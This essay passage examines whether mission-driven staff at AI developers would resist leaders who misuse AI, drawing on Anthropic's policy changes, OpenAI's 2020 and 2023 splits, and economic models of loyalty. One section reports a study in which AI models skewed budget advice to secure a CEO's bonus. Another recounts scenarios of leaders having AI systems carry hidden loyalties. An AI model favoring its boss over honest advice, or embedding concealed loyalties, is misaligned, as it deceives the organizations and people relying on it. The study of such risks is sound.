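The revision also weakened the objection an employee can raise against her leaders. Under the old policy, she could say that the company had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards and must stop. Now she can say that it missed a goal it never promised to meet. The outside reviewers partly make up for this, since they will see the risk reports with few or no redactions and can contradict the leadership in public. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also dates each revision, including four more between April and July, so an employee can at least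 see when the standard changed.

Leaders can also read a mission more strictly than their staff do. When Anthropic's finance team complained that filters against bioweapons questions cut into margins, Amodei insisted on keeping them, according to a person who spoke to Weinberg and colleagues. He was more flexible about investment. Anthropic took money from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, although he had written that AI should help democracies weaken autocracies from within. He told staff that it is hard to run a company on the principle that no bad person should profit from its success. He may have been right both times, but he was the one who decided how strictly to apply the mission, and employees heard the explanation from him.

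### Interpreters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has also built its mission into how it manages people. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2020 that its criteria for pay levels included how well employees had absorbed the company's charter, and that it expected the most senior employees to hold others to it. Taken seriously, the second requirement would oblige those employees to hold the chief executive to the charter. OpenAI's leaders have also revised their early commitments. As Futurism noted, the company began with a commitment to transparency, then took billions from Microsoft and stopped publishing its source code.

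For several years, though, more than one person interpreted OpenAI's mission. Amodei ran its safety team, and in 2018 he proposed requiring companies and governments to follow democratic and human rights norms before getting access to its most advanced AI. Other leaders objected that OpenAI had no expertise in judging this, and the proposal failed. The next year, a former OpenAI leader told Weinberg and colleagues, the safety team held up a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for several months out of concern about GPT-3, a model OpenAI had not yet trained. The same person said the team "felt like a priesthood". Colleagues resented it, and two people recalled that groups under Amodei kept many of their Slack channels and code repositories private. Still, a chief executive whose safety team can challenge his reading of the mission is more restrained than one whose staff all share it. Much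 of that restraint must have gone when Amodei and his closest colleagues left.

Google, as DeepMind's parent company, makes the final decisions. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, defended the change in a blog post with the Google executive James Manyika, arguing that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. Employees who had joined because they admired Hassabis then heard him explain why a promise no longer applied, much as Anthropic's employees did with their own leaders a year later. Kaplan and Hassabis both appealed to competition. A leader who wants to drop a safeguard can always make that argument, because there is always some competitor.

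### Why shared belief may not mean obedience

Anthropic's defenders can point out that staff often contradict Amodei, but his openness to argument may also make them more loyal to him. "You can basically have an argument with him in Slack", a person close to him told Weinberg and colleagues, and he answers in good faith as a peer, which few chief executives of companies that size would do. The same person gave this as a reason why employees stay loyal to him, and Vendrov's experience suggests how that could work. An employee who gets a careful answer from the chief executive will probably trust him more afterward, whether or not the answer was right. A list of important decisions that Amodei reversed because staff objected would count against the critics, but the profile reports none. Staff can also argue on Slack only about decisions they know of, and the chief executive Ruth describes would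 send a private message.

The witnesses are a selected group too. Most of the critical accounts come from former employees, often anonymous, or from investors and rivals, and reporters choose the most striking quotations. But discounting people because they left is hard to justify here. If Schneider is right, people who disagreed with the leadership would be expected to leave, and the current employees who praise it are as selected as its critics. Neither group's accounts can show how the typical employee would behave under pressure.

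The objection that shared belief is not obedience seems to me the best of the replies, though it needs qualifying.

Many of Anthropic's early staff worried about AI before they had heard of Amodei, so they share his belief but didn't get it from him. Some also keep a certain distance from him. Employees have jokingly called his preoccupation with Altman "Sama Derangement Syndrome", after Altman's Twitter handle, which devoted followers wouldn't usually do.

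People outside Anthropic also interpret its mission. Nolan described how prominent figures in AI safety, once among the company's closest allies, broke with it before its stock market listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Employees who still listen to such people hear a view of what the mission requires that doesn't come from the company. But the break could make employees less likely to listen, if they come to see these people as opponents. The critic Mikhail Samin has urged Anthropic's staff to "stop deferring to Dario on politics" (*Mikhail Samin's Shortform*), but he assumes that they do defer, which is the point in dispute.

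Some current employees do speak up. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) recounts that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and publicly warned that the industry was gambling with people's lives, two of Anthropic's research leaders backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of human extinction this decade above ten percent. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems, added that the people who know the technology best are the most alarmed, and that competitive pressure keeps them working on it. Both men were willing to raise the alarm two months before the company went public. But Anthropic's leaders had also cited competitive pressure when they dropped the pledge to stop.

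## The case that bargaining power and outside rules matter more than belief

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks could probably have found new jobs within a week if Anthropic had dismissed them for their warnings. People who hold a third position think that being able to find another job so easily explains more about who speaks up than the two men's beliefs do. They expect an employee to resist a leader if she can bear the consequences, the company would struggle to replace her, and someone outside will protect her. They think that without these conditions, someone with excellent values will usually do as she is told, though she will feel bad about it.

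This position has practical appeal because an employer can only guess at a candidate's values, while anyone with access to her contracts can see what she would lose by refusing an order. Companies and legislatures can also change what she would lose.

### Why a ruler may prefer a mediocre minister

Economists have applied a version of the argument to dictators. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a ruler's enemies try to win over his chief minister, the vizier. An able vizier is dangerous because he can better judge which enemies are strong enough to succeed.

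Suppose half of all plots succeed, and a vizier gains 100 by joining one that succeeds and loses 150 by joining one that fails. A vizier who cannot tell strong plots from weak ones would lose 25 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. One who can tell them apart joins the strong plots and reports the weak ones, which makes him more dangerous to the ruler.

An able minister also has less to fear from the ruler's fall, as Zakharov (2016) argued in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*. In his model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and this choice determines the ruler's chance of staying in power. If the ruler falls, the subordinate loses his post, but a later ruler may hire him.

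Suppose a minister's post is worth 100 to whoever holds it. If the ruler falls, the next ruler would hire an able minister with 80 percent probability and a mediocre one with 20 percent, so the able minister would lose 20 on average and the mediocre one 80. Either man can raise the ruler's chance of survival from 50 to 80 percent by spying on his colleagues, but he would lose 10 in effort and friendships. The mediocre minister spies because he gains 0.3 × 80 = 24, while the able minister does not because he would gain only 0.3 × 20 = 6.

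The ruler has to weigh this against the able minister's better work. If that work is worth 30 to him, he should choose the mediocre minister whenever he values staying in power at more than 100, because raising his chance of survival by 30 percentage points is then worth more than 30. In Zakharov's model, rulers who care about economic performance therefore hire abler subordinates and have shorter tenures.

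A leader's stake in keeping power can also grow over time. In a later paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes a ruler safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He then puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence, and makes disastrous decisions that better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop. A chief executive who has already done something improper may similarly have more to fear from an independent colleague, and more reason to replace her.

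These models simplify a great deal. One co-author called the 2011 paper's model a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning it gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. Companies also differ from dictatorships. Zakharov's minister can't get hired elsewhere until the ruler falls, whereas an AI researcher can join a rival while her old boss is still in charge. That should make her less dependent on him, but she may just leave quietly, which does nothing to stop her boss.

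### Researchers whom rivals would hire

The best AI researchers have very good outside options. In the summer of 2026, Axios reported, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she had co-founded, and reports that she was rejoining OpenAI appeared within days. Several researchers whom Meta had recruited at great expense soon left again. If a chief executive asked one of these people to do something improper, they would lose little by refusing, and the executive would know it.

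Ruth, who maintains a log, is less famous. A rival might well hire her but would not compete for her, and her chief executive could replace her. If she resigned, he would ask the next engineer to switch off the log. Her ability to find another job protects others only if it makes her willing to stay and refuse to switch it off, or to explain publicly why she left.

Her options may also be less independent of one another than they look. Axios describes the leading developers as a tightly connected ecosystem whose members invest in one another, buy one another's services and hire from the same small pool. Several of them might be reluctant to hire someone known for exposing her last employer, or they might welcome her as proof of their own good conduct. There are too few cases to know.

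Belief also affects how much an outside option is worth. An employee who thinks every other developer is reckless won't much want a job at one of them, however well it pays. A chief executive who persuades his staff that only their company can be trusted therefore makes their outside options less attractive without changing their contracts. People who stress bargaining power can't entirely ignore what employees believe.

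### Staff with shares

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed what its employees stood to lose. At the offer price of $83 a share, its roughly 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each, as Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. Holdings varied widely. Fore reported that at least 400 early hires held $100 million or more. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cited estimates of 600 people at that level and up to 2,800 with more than $10 million. That would leave about 2,500 employees with $10 million or less, under a quarter of the average.

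Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. At the offer price, someone with the average holding could sell about $4.4 million of stock on the first day and another $15.4 million some months later, before tax. Either sum would let most people refuse an order without worrying about their next salary.

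Shares can also keep people in a job, depending on whether the shares have vested. An employee owns her vested shares, even if she isn't yet allowed to sell them, and normally keeps them if the company dismisses her. Unvested shares are only promised to her, and she usually loses them when she leaves. Many technology companies vest a grant over four years, with nothing before the first anniversary. Suppose Ruth has such a grant, worth $8 million, and joined nine months ago, which is about the median tenure that Kedrosky estimated for Anthropic. She owns none of it yet. If she thinks there is an even chance that refusing will get her dismissed, refusing costs her $4 million on average. A colleague who joined four years ago on the same terms would lose none of those shares. A rival company might replace the lost grant to recruit a star researcher, but it probably wouldn't for Ruth.

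The newest employees therefore have the most to lose relative to their wealth. The early hires have enough money to object to misuse, so if they stay silent, financial need won't be the reason. They have also spent the most time with the founders.

All shareholders have some interest in avoiding a scandal. If a scandal cut Anthropic's share price by 5 percent, the average employee would lose $2.2 million on paper, and the staff as a whole would lose $11.6 billion. Ruth's colleagues might therefore prefer that she raise the matter privately, or not at all. But misuse that became public later could cost them far more, so those who expect it to become public have a financial reason to stop it early.

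Wealth's effect on courage is hard to predict. Losing $20 million out of $40 million would not change most people's lives much, but they may not feel that way. A financial adviser to newly rich technology workers told Axios that engineers with a lot of equity often ask her what would happen if their good fortune ended.

Shares give leaders more power over employees at some companies than at others. Employees of unlisted developers such as OpenAI can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges or permits a sale, so they depend on management for longer. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, a much larger business, and a scandal at DeepMind would probably affect Alphabet's share price less than one at OpenAI would affect OpenAI's.

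### When AI systems do the work

An employee's bargaining power lasts only as long as the company needs her. Some researchers told Axios that they see a narrowing window to command a premium for their expertise, because AI systems may eventually do much of the work of improving AI. The researchers these companies need most are helping to build such systems, and so to make themselves less necessary. Weng's new job at OpenAI was reportedly on this problem. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's listing documents that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI.

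Forethought describes how a leader could replace human staff, whose allegiance he has to earn and can lose, with AI systems built to obey him unwaveringly. The systems would not strike, and no human worker would be left on the project to alert a regulator. He could then order them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later ones, perhaps including systems that run weapons. Eventually he could also replace the allies who had helped him.

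A leader may not need to plan from the start to give an AI system a secret loyalty. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers persuade the company that this would harm productivity. The system will later insert a secret loyalty on request if no law forbids it. The engineers had been a safeguard against such requests, and the company lost that safeguard through an ordinary policy argument.

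Automation also improves the odds for a leader who cannot choose his helpers, by reducing the number he needs. If half the staff would refuse him, his chance of success is about 3 percent when he needs five people, 25 percent when he needs two, and 50 percent when he needs one. When he needs nobody, his chance no longer depends on how the company hired.

Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, since there will be pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms. Full automation will also take time. Until then, the few people who still supervise the AI systems may become more important than any engineer is today, because the leader has no one else to ask. Ruth could be one of them if her log also covers what the AI systems do. This gives a company in that position a strong reason to select those people carefully, by values among other things.

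### Whether AI systems favor the boss

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether AI models favor their supervisor without being told to. Eight models, each from a different company, advised a fictional firm on how much of an investment to fund. A memo disclosed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, the forecast cleared that target by $40,000. In the other half, it fell $30,000 short, and canceling a $75,000 research program or an $80,000 marketing campaign would secure the bonus.

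The instructions told every model to be objective and consider long-term value, and said that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Across 5,757 trials, models recommended larger cuts when the bonus was at stake. The increase was 8.1 percent of the budget for models reporting to the chief executive, 3.5 percent for those reporting to the board and 4.3 percent for those reporting to the auditor. The bonus did not affect a third type of decision, an equipment purchase that left operating income unchanged.

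Any adviser might reasonably respond to a shortfall in income, so the evidence of loyalty is the gap between the chief executive and the others. The gap with the auditor was 3.8 points, which could be chance (one-sided p = 0.065). The gap with the board and auditor combined was 4.2 points, which is less likely to be chance (p = 0.027). A follow-up on four models gives better evidence. The models always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. The bonus increased the cuts by 12.2 points when it went to the chief executive and by 4.2 points when it went to the other executive.

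Five of the eight models responded significantly to the chief executive's bonus. OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. Several of the eight were small or dated when So and Imas ran them in April 2026, so the results may not hold for the models that companies would use to replace engineers. In a second experiment, So and Imas told the models how much future value the cut would destroy, and the gap with the auditor was 7.8 points. But they had left out a model that showed a strong effect in the opposite direction, and including it reduced the gap to 4.2 points.

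A model that trims a research budget to help its boss is still very different from one that would help him seize power. The study also had no human comparison, and ambitious vice presidents might have done the same or worse. Still, nobody had trained these models to be loyal to a fictional chief executive, and two sentences about whom they reported to seem to have been enough to make some of them favor their boss.

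Telling the models to consider all stakeholders hardly reduced the effect of the bonus. Telling them that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation reduced its effect from 9.7 points to 1.9. Whoever writes the instructions therefore has considerable control over whose side such a system takes, so if the chief executive writes them, the company needs someone else to read them.

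### A supervisor who can say no

If staff are going to lose their leverage, it makes sense to write some of it into rules while they still have it. Anthropic has given its employees some formal voting power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, while a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Other employees get a special class of stock that lets them vote on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these as tie-breaker votes.

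Mowshowitz reads the rule as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, the employees could either help founders escape the trust's control or block them. Their choice would depend on whom they follow, so the rule gives their loyalties more weight.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that depends less on employees. Each frontier developer would house an independent team with the same access as staff and the power to halt a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting AI agents act outside a closed test environment. A concern would go to a named senior person, then the board, then an outside body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to halt would not report to the chief executive, who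 could not dismiss them. Developers would pay for the teams through a pooled fund, so that none paid its own supervisor.

The model is bank supervision, in which officials can escalate from a question to a warning to an order. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out that the plan gives evaluators neither independent funding nor the power to stop anything. A contract could provide both without a new law.

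In the terms of Zakharov's model, the proposal gives one person an outside option that the chief executive cannot remove. This is an advantage over relying on Ruth, whose job and shares he can take away.

But rules work only if people are willing to invoke them, and Rosenbacke and colleagues give the best example. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and expressed concerns for years. It never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor inside an AI company would also depend on the company for information, and may have worked there or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a waiting period between working for the company and supervising it, but accept that no measure would make supervisors fully independent. They also concede that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a company facing a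 costly halt can withdraw or move the work elsewhere. Three of them build tools for reviewing decisions and disclose this as an interest.

The proposal also fits Ruth's case badly. Switching off the log for one account is neither a training run nor a release, and it need not involve an agent leaving its test environment, so the supervisor could not halt it unless the list of actions it can halt were longer. The supervisor would also have to learn of the request. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record who made each consequential decision and who objected, and to keep objectors' names from the public, but a chief executive who wants secrecy would try to keep his request out of the record. Somebody would then have to report it. Whistleblower protection would make reporting safer, but that person would still have to decide that the request was worth reporting.

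### Where the three positions disagree

The positions differ first on what employees do when the leader and the mission conflict. Supporters of mission-aligned hiring expect them to follow the mission, while critics expect them to follow the leader, often without noticing a conflict. People who stress bargaining power expect them to go where their jobs and shares are safest, which could be with the leader, the board or a rival company.

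They also disagree about whether commitment makes people more or less likely to object. Commitment gives an employee a reason to speak up, but it may also make her more trusting and less able to imagine working elsewhere. If the third position is right, two employees with the same amount to lose should be about equally likely to object, even if one is more committed.

The remaining dispute is whether leaders can pick compliant people regardless of what the average employee is like. A leader who fills the important jobs himself could choose people because they believe in him or because they have nowhere else to work.

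## Whom OpenAI's staff followed in the splits of 2020 and 2023

OpenAI has split twice over who should lead it, and both times the people on each side said they were serving its mission. In late 2020, a group around Dario Amodei left and founded Anthropic. In November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and within five days he had a deal to return. Few other episodes have forced staff at a frontier developer to choose a side so publicly, though neither was designed to test the three positions.

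### The group that left with Dario Amodei

Daniela Amodei said in a 2026 interview at Stanford that the original group that left OpenAI had seven people, including herself and her brother, and that some more joined soon after (The Transcript Desk, *Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the siblings left with nearly a dozen other employees (republished by To Vima). Its count probably includes the people who joined soon after.

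Daniela Amodei said that she and Dario had both managed all five of the other co-founders at OpenAI. She saw this as an advantage, since they already knew how to work together and give one another feedback. She had known two of the five for about 15 years, and two had once been roommates. Neither account shows who managed the other people who left.

The founders' stated reasons concern both the mission and the people in charge of it. Dario told Fortune (2023) that a group within OpenAI had come to share a strong belief after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models. In a 2026 Bloomberg interview reported by Business Today (2026), he said more bluntly that there was no point in arguing with people if "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". According to The Decoder, he has also said that he left because he no longer trusted the leadership's sincerity, not over technical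 disagreements. Daniela told her Stanford audience that the group was running toward something, not away from anything.

Former employees gave Nolan a similar account, saying the group that left mainly thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Dario had clashed personally. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a press report in which two people familiar with the split traced it to disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

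The Journal, which interviewed current and former employees of both companies, found many personal conflicts. Dario, then research director, wanted to keep Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, off the language project that led to the GPT models. Daniela, who co-led that project, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join it. Dario also complained that Altman underplayed his contributions. Altman visited him at home to persuade him not to leave, but Dario insisted on reporting directly to the board and refused to work with Brockman.

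Reporting to the board, as Dario demanded, would have given him more power. It would also have let one of the leaders most worried about safety reach the board without going through the chief executive, which is a sensible safeguard. His colleagues therefore had no easy way to tell whether he cared more about his own ambition or the mission.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a long memo distinguishing market companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from public-good companies, which do safety research and address AI's wider dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal was three parts public good to one part market. The people who left with him therefore had both a manager and a purpose to follow, though he had written the purpose himself.

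The five co-founders gave up jobs at an established laboratory for a company that did not exist yet, which clearly showed commitment. But they would probably have left whether they were loyal to the mission or to the Amodeis, so their departure does not show which loyalty moved them. Better evidence would come from people who shared Dario Amodei's worries but had never worked for him, or who had worked for him but did not share his worries.

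Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, belongs roughly to the first group. She later testified that OpenAI's mission had attracted her, according to Piedmont Exedra, and she started there in 2021, just after Dario's group had left, citing much the same mission. She is only one newcomer and may have known little about the quarrel, but her choice suggests that caring about the mission was not enough to make a person follow Dario, and that knowing him probably helped.

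### Five days in November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and was supposed to put its mission ahead of profit. Hetzner (2023) recalled in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that employees and investors had accepted that the charter "always comes first", even at the expense of their financial stake. On paper, the directors also had the authority to decide whether the chief executive was serving the mission.

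Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, was one of the directors. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but had thought it impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he wrote them a 52-page memo. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. In the memo he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another, as Fortune (2026) also reported.

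The board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their ability to do their job (Fortune, 2023). It also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit the company. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, resigned the same day in solidarity, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

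Murati soon moved to rehire Altman. Sutskever testified that the executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Helen Toner, another director, replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, promised that Sunday to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who joined them. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had feared a mass departure and wanted to stop the two men from starting a new company or joining a rival. "We wanted to hang on to the band", he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

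The staff letter appeared on Monday, and Neowin printed it in full in *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The employees wrote that the way the board had removed Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and company". They complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, and they objected to Toner's remark about destroying the company. They said they would leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone, unless every director resigned and the board reinstated both men.

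Reports give different totals because the number of signatures rose all day. Neowin counted nearly 500. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported more than 700 by the afternoon, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gave 738 at 5:10 p.m. Eastern time, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of 95 percent. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to people with direct knowledge whom the Financial Times cited in a report that The Irish Times published as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Personnel Today later printed both 708 and 747, but the lower figure is most likely an earlier count. The best final number is therefore 747, or 97 percent, which leaves 23 employees who did not sign.

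Sutskever was one of the 747. He posted on Monday that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company. OpenAI announced a deal with Altman on Tuesday. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, including Toner and Sutskever.

### Loyalty to Altman or belief in the mission

Brockman and the three researchers resigned at once, before they had other jobs or knew what their colleagues would do. They are the best evidence that the staff acted out of personal loyalty to Altman, but they were four people out of about 770. Others may have resigned without reporters noticing, though probably not many. If personal loyalty explained what the staff did, you would expect many to have resigned this way. Most employees threatened to leave only after Microsoft had promised them jobs.

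Several people who knew the case against Altman took it seriously and still supported his return, which personal loyalty would not predict either. Sutskever thought that Altman should go and voted to dismiss him. He testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, who moved to rehire Altman within days. In her testimony for the 2026 trial, Murati said that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The number of signatures therefore overstates how many people were loyal to him, perhaps greatly.

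The letter's appeals to the mission support a second explanation, that staff thought the board was harming the mission. These appeals are weak evidence on their own, because the board's job was to protect the mission and anyone trying to persuade or shame the directors would have mentioned it. The employees also threatened to move to a large commercial company that had never adopted the charter, which fits badly with this explanation.

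Campbell disliked the prospect of working for Microsoft and cared about who replaced the directors, as would be expected of someone who signed for the mission's sake. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reported her testimony that she signed the threat to join Microsoft because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up there, and she thought Microsoft was even less likely to be devoted to safety. She was later concerned that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. She quit in 2024, when OpenAI dissolved her team, which prepared for the risks of very capable AI. About half the team also left rather than take other jobs at OpenAI.

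Campbell described her motives two and a half years afterward, as a witness for a man suing OpenAI, so some caution is reasonable. But her resignation supports her account, because an employee devoted to Altman, or mainly interested in her shares, would have had less reason to leave when the company ended its work on her subject.

### The share sale, colleagues and the board's silence

Toner has given other reasons why staff backed Altman. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024) reports an interview in which she pointed to a coming tender offer, which would let employees sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. They could lose the money from that sale if the company fell apart.

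If the sale was the main motive, employees with many shares to sell should have signed first, and recent hires should have signed later or in smaller numbers. No published count breaks the signatures down by shareholding or length of service. But 97 percent of the staff signed, so the signers must have included people who had little to gain from the sale. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal, he was not worried about losing his equity. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and it had grown in value.

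The share sale also gave staff a reason to prefer Altman's return to a move to Microsoft. Microsoft had promised them jobs, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay, but neither promise would necessarily have replaced the value of their shares. The job offers made it less risky for staff to threaten to leave, while the shares made them hope they wouldn't have to. This is close to what people who stress employees' outside options would expect, though the staff could still have been sincere about the mission.

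Toner also said that employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Bret Taylor, the new board chair, responded by citing an outside law firm's review, which concluded that the old board had not fired Altman over concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. That conclusion does not address whether employees were afraid.

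If pressure from colleagues explained many signatures, the later signers should have been less convinced than the early ones, and a secret ballot would have produced a smaller majority. The number of signatures rose from about 500 to 747 in a day, which is consistent with such pressure but also with people hearing about the letter at different times. The Financial Times reported that staff had put increasing pressure on Sutskever over the weekend to change his position. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Her account was secondhand, and employees may have welcomed the calls.

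The letter worked through visible support, unlike Singh's coup plotters, who relied on silence. Once 738 people had signed, the remaining 32 knew that they were a tiny minority and that Altman would probably be back. If 500 employees signed out of conviction and another 247 because they did not want to be left out, people outside the company would see the same total as if all 747 had been convinced.

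The board made all this easier by failing to explain itself. It had told almost nobody except its lawyers in advance because, Toner said, Altman would have tried to undermine the directors if he had found out. That fear was reasonable, but because of the secrecy, most staff first heard of the dispute from a vague public statement and then from Altman's allies. Even Nadella could not get clear answers from the directors, and he suspected "jealousies" were involved.

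If this failure was decisive, many employees would not have signed the letter had they seen good evidence. Mission-minded employees in particular might have accepted the dismissal if they had seen proof that Altman misled the board about safety. Toner says that on several occasions he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need an internal safety board's review before its launch in India.

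But publishing Sutskever's memo might not have been enough. He testified that he had not spoken to several of the people it named as witnesses, and that he later realized he did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review of GPT-4 Turbo. Much of what he wrote came from Murati, whom he fully believed. He also said the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. OpenAI's executives could have attacked the weakest claims, and employees with no direct knowledge would have had to decide whom to trust. Sutskever and Murati knew the evidence better than almost anyone, and both still backed Altman's return.

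### Saving the company

Sutskever and Campbell gave nearly the same reason for signing the letter. Sutskever testified at the trial that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Campbell said she understood that Altman's return was the best way to keep it from disintegrating. The letter itself referred to "the company we work for and cherish". These statements express loyalty to the organization, which may explain what staff did during the five days before Altman's return better than loyalty to the mission or to him.

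Suppose an employee values OpenAI without Altman at 10, OpenAI with Altman at 8 and a collapsed OpenAI at 0. She would prefer that he leave, but if she thinks the company has less than an 80 percent chance of surviving without him, she does better to support his return. By signing, she adds to the number of people threatening to leave, which makes the company less likely to survive without him and gives her colleagues a stronger reason to sign too. So the staff could demand Altman's return almost unanimously even if every one of them wanted a different chief executive.

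Microsoft's offer gave Altman an advantage by making it believable that much of OpenAI could move with him. A chief executive without such a backer would have had to rely more on personal loyalty, and the same staff might have accepted his removal, complained for some months and kept working.

A plan the board discussed that weekend gives more evidence of loyalty to the organization. According to Sutskever's deposition, the directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would take charge, though he did not know which side had suggested it. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board. Sutskever remembered that Anthropic's side expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles, which soon ended the talks. Drew noted that the merger could have put Dario in charge of OpenAI three years after Dario had left it.

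Sutskever said he was very unhappy about the plan to merge with Anthropic, while the other directors were much more supportive. Asked why he opposed it, he answered, "I just didn't want to." He was not protecting Altman, whom he had just voted to dismiss. Someone who cared only about safe AI would have had some reason to consider merging with a company founded for that purpose, although he might also have doubted Anthropic's leaders or feared concentrating so much capability in one company. Sutskever's answer sounds more like attachment to the laboratory he had helped to build.

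### What the staff were never asked to do

The trial testimony has not settled whether Altman deserved to be dismissed. Elon Musk, another co-founder, had sued, alleging that Altman and Brockman betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit purpose. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury did not have to decide why 747 people had signed a letter. Several witnesses had a stake in their accounts. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Sutskever thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

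If the directors were right, Altman had resisted the people whose job was to check him, which is one of the warning signs of leadership misuse. But he had not asked the staff to help him do it. OpenAI's employees had to decide whether to accept a dismissal that the board would not explain, which is different from being asked to switch off a log, as Ruth is by her chief executive. An engineer who signed the letter could refuse an improper order from Altman the following week without being inconsistent.

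The 2023 split counts against a strong version of the case for mission-aligned hiring. Employees who had accepted that the charter comes first did not defer to the board that was supposed to uphold it. They followed their own or their executives' judgment of what the mission required, and they used the mission as an argument against the board. That is a problem for any company that expects staff to support its board against a chief executive merely because they believe in the company's purpose. The board would also need to have earned their trust beforehand and be able to show them evidence.

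The 2020 split is harder to use as evidence against either view, because the decision by Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI fits both. The hopeful view is that people will leave a leader they think is failing the mission, and the critical view is that they will follow the leader whose version of the mission they have learned. Some of the founders may have done both without noticing the difference.

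Some of the 23 employees who did not sign the 2023 letter may have trusted the board or refused to sign under pressure, and others may just have been on vacation.

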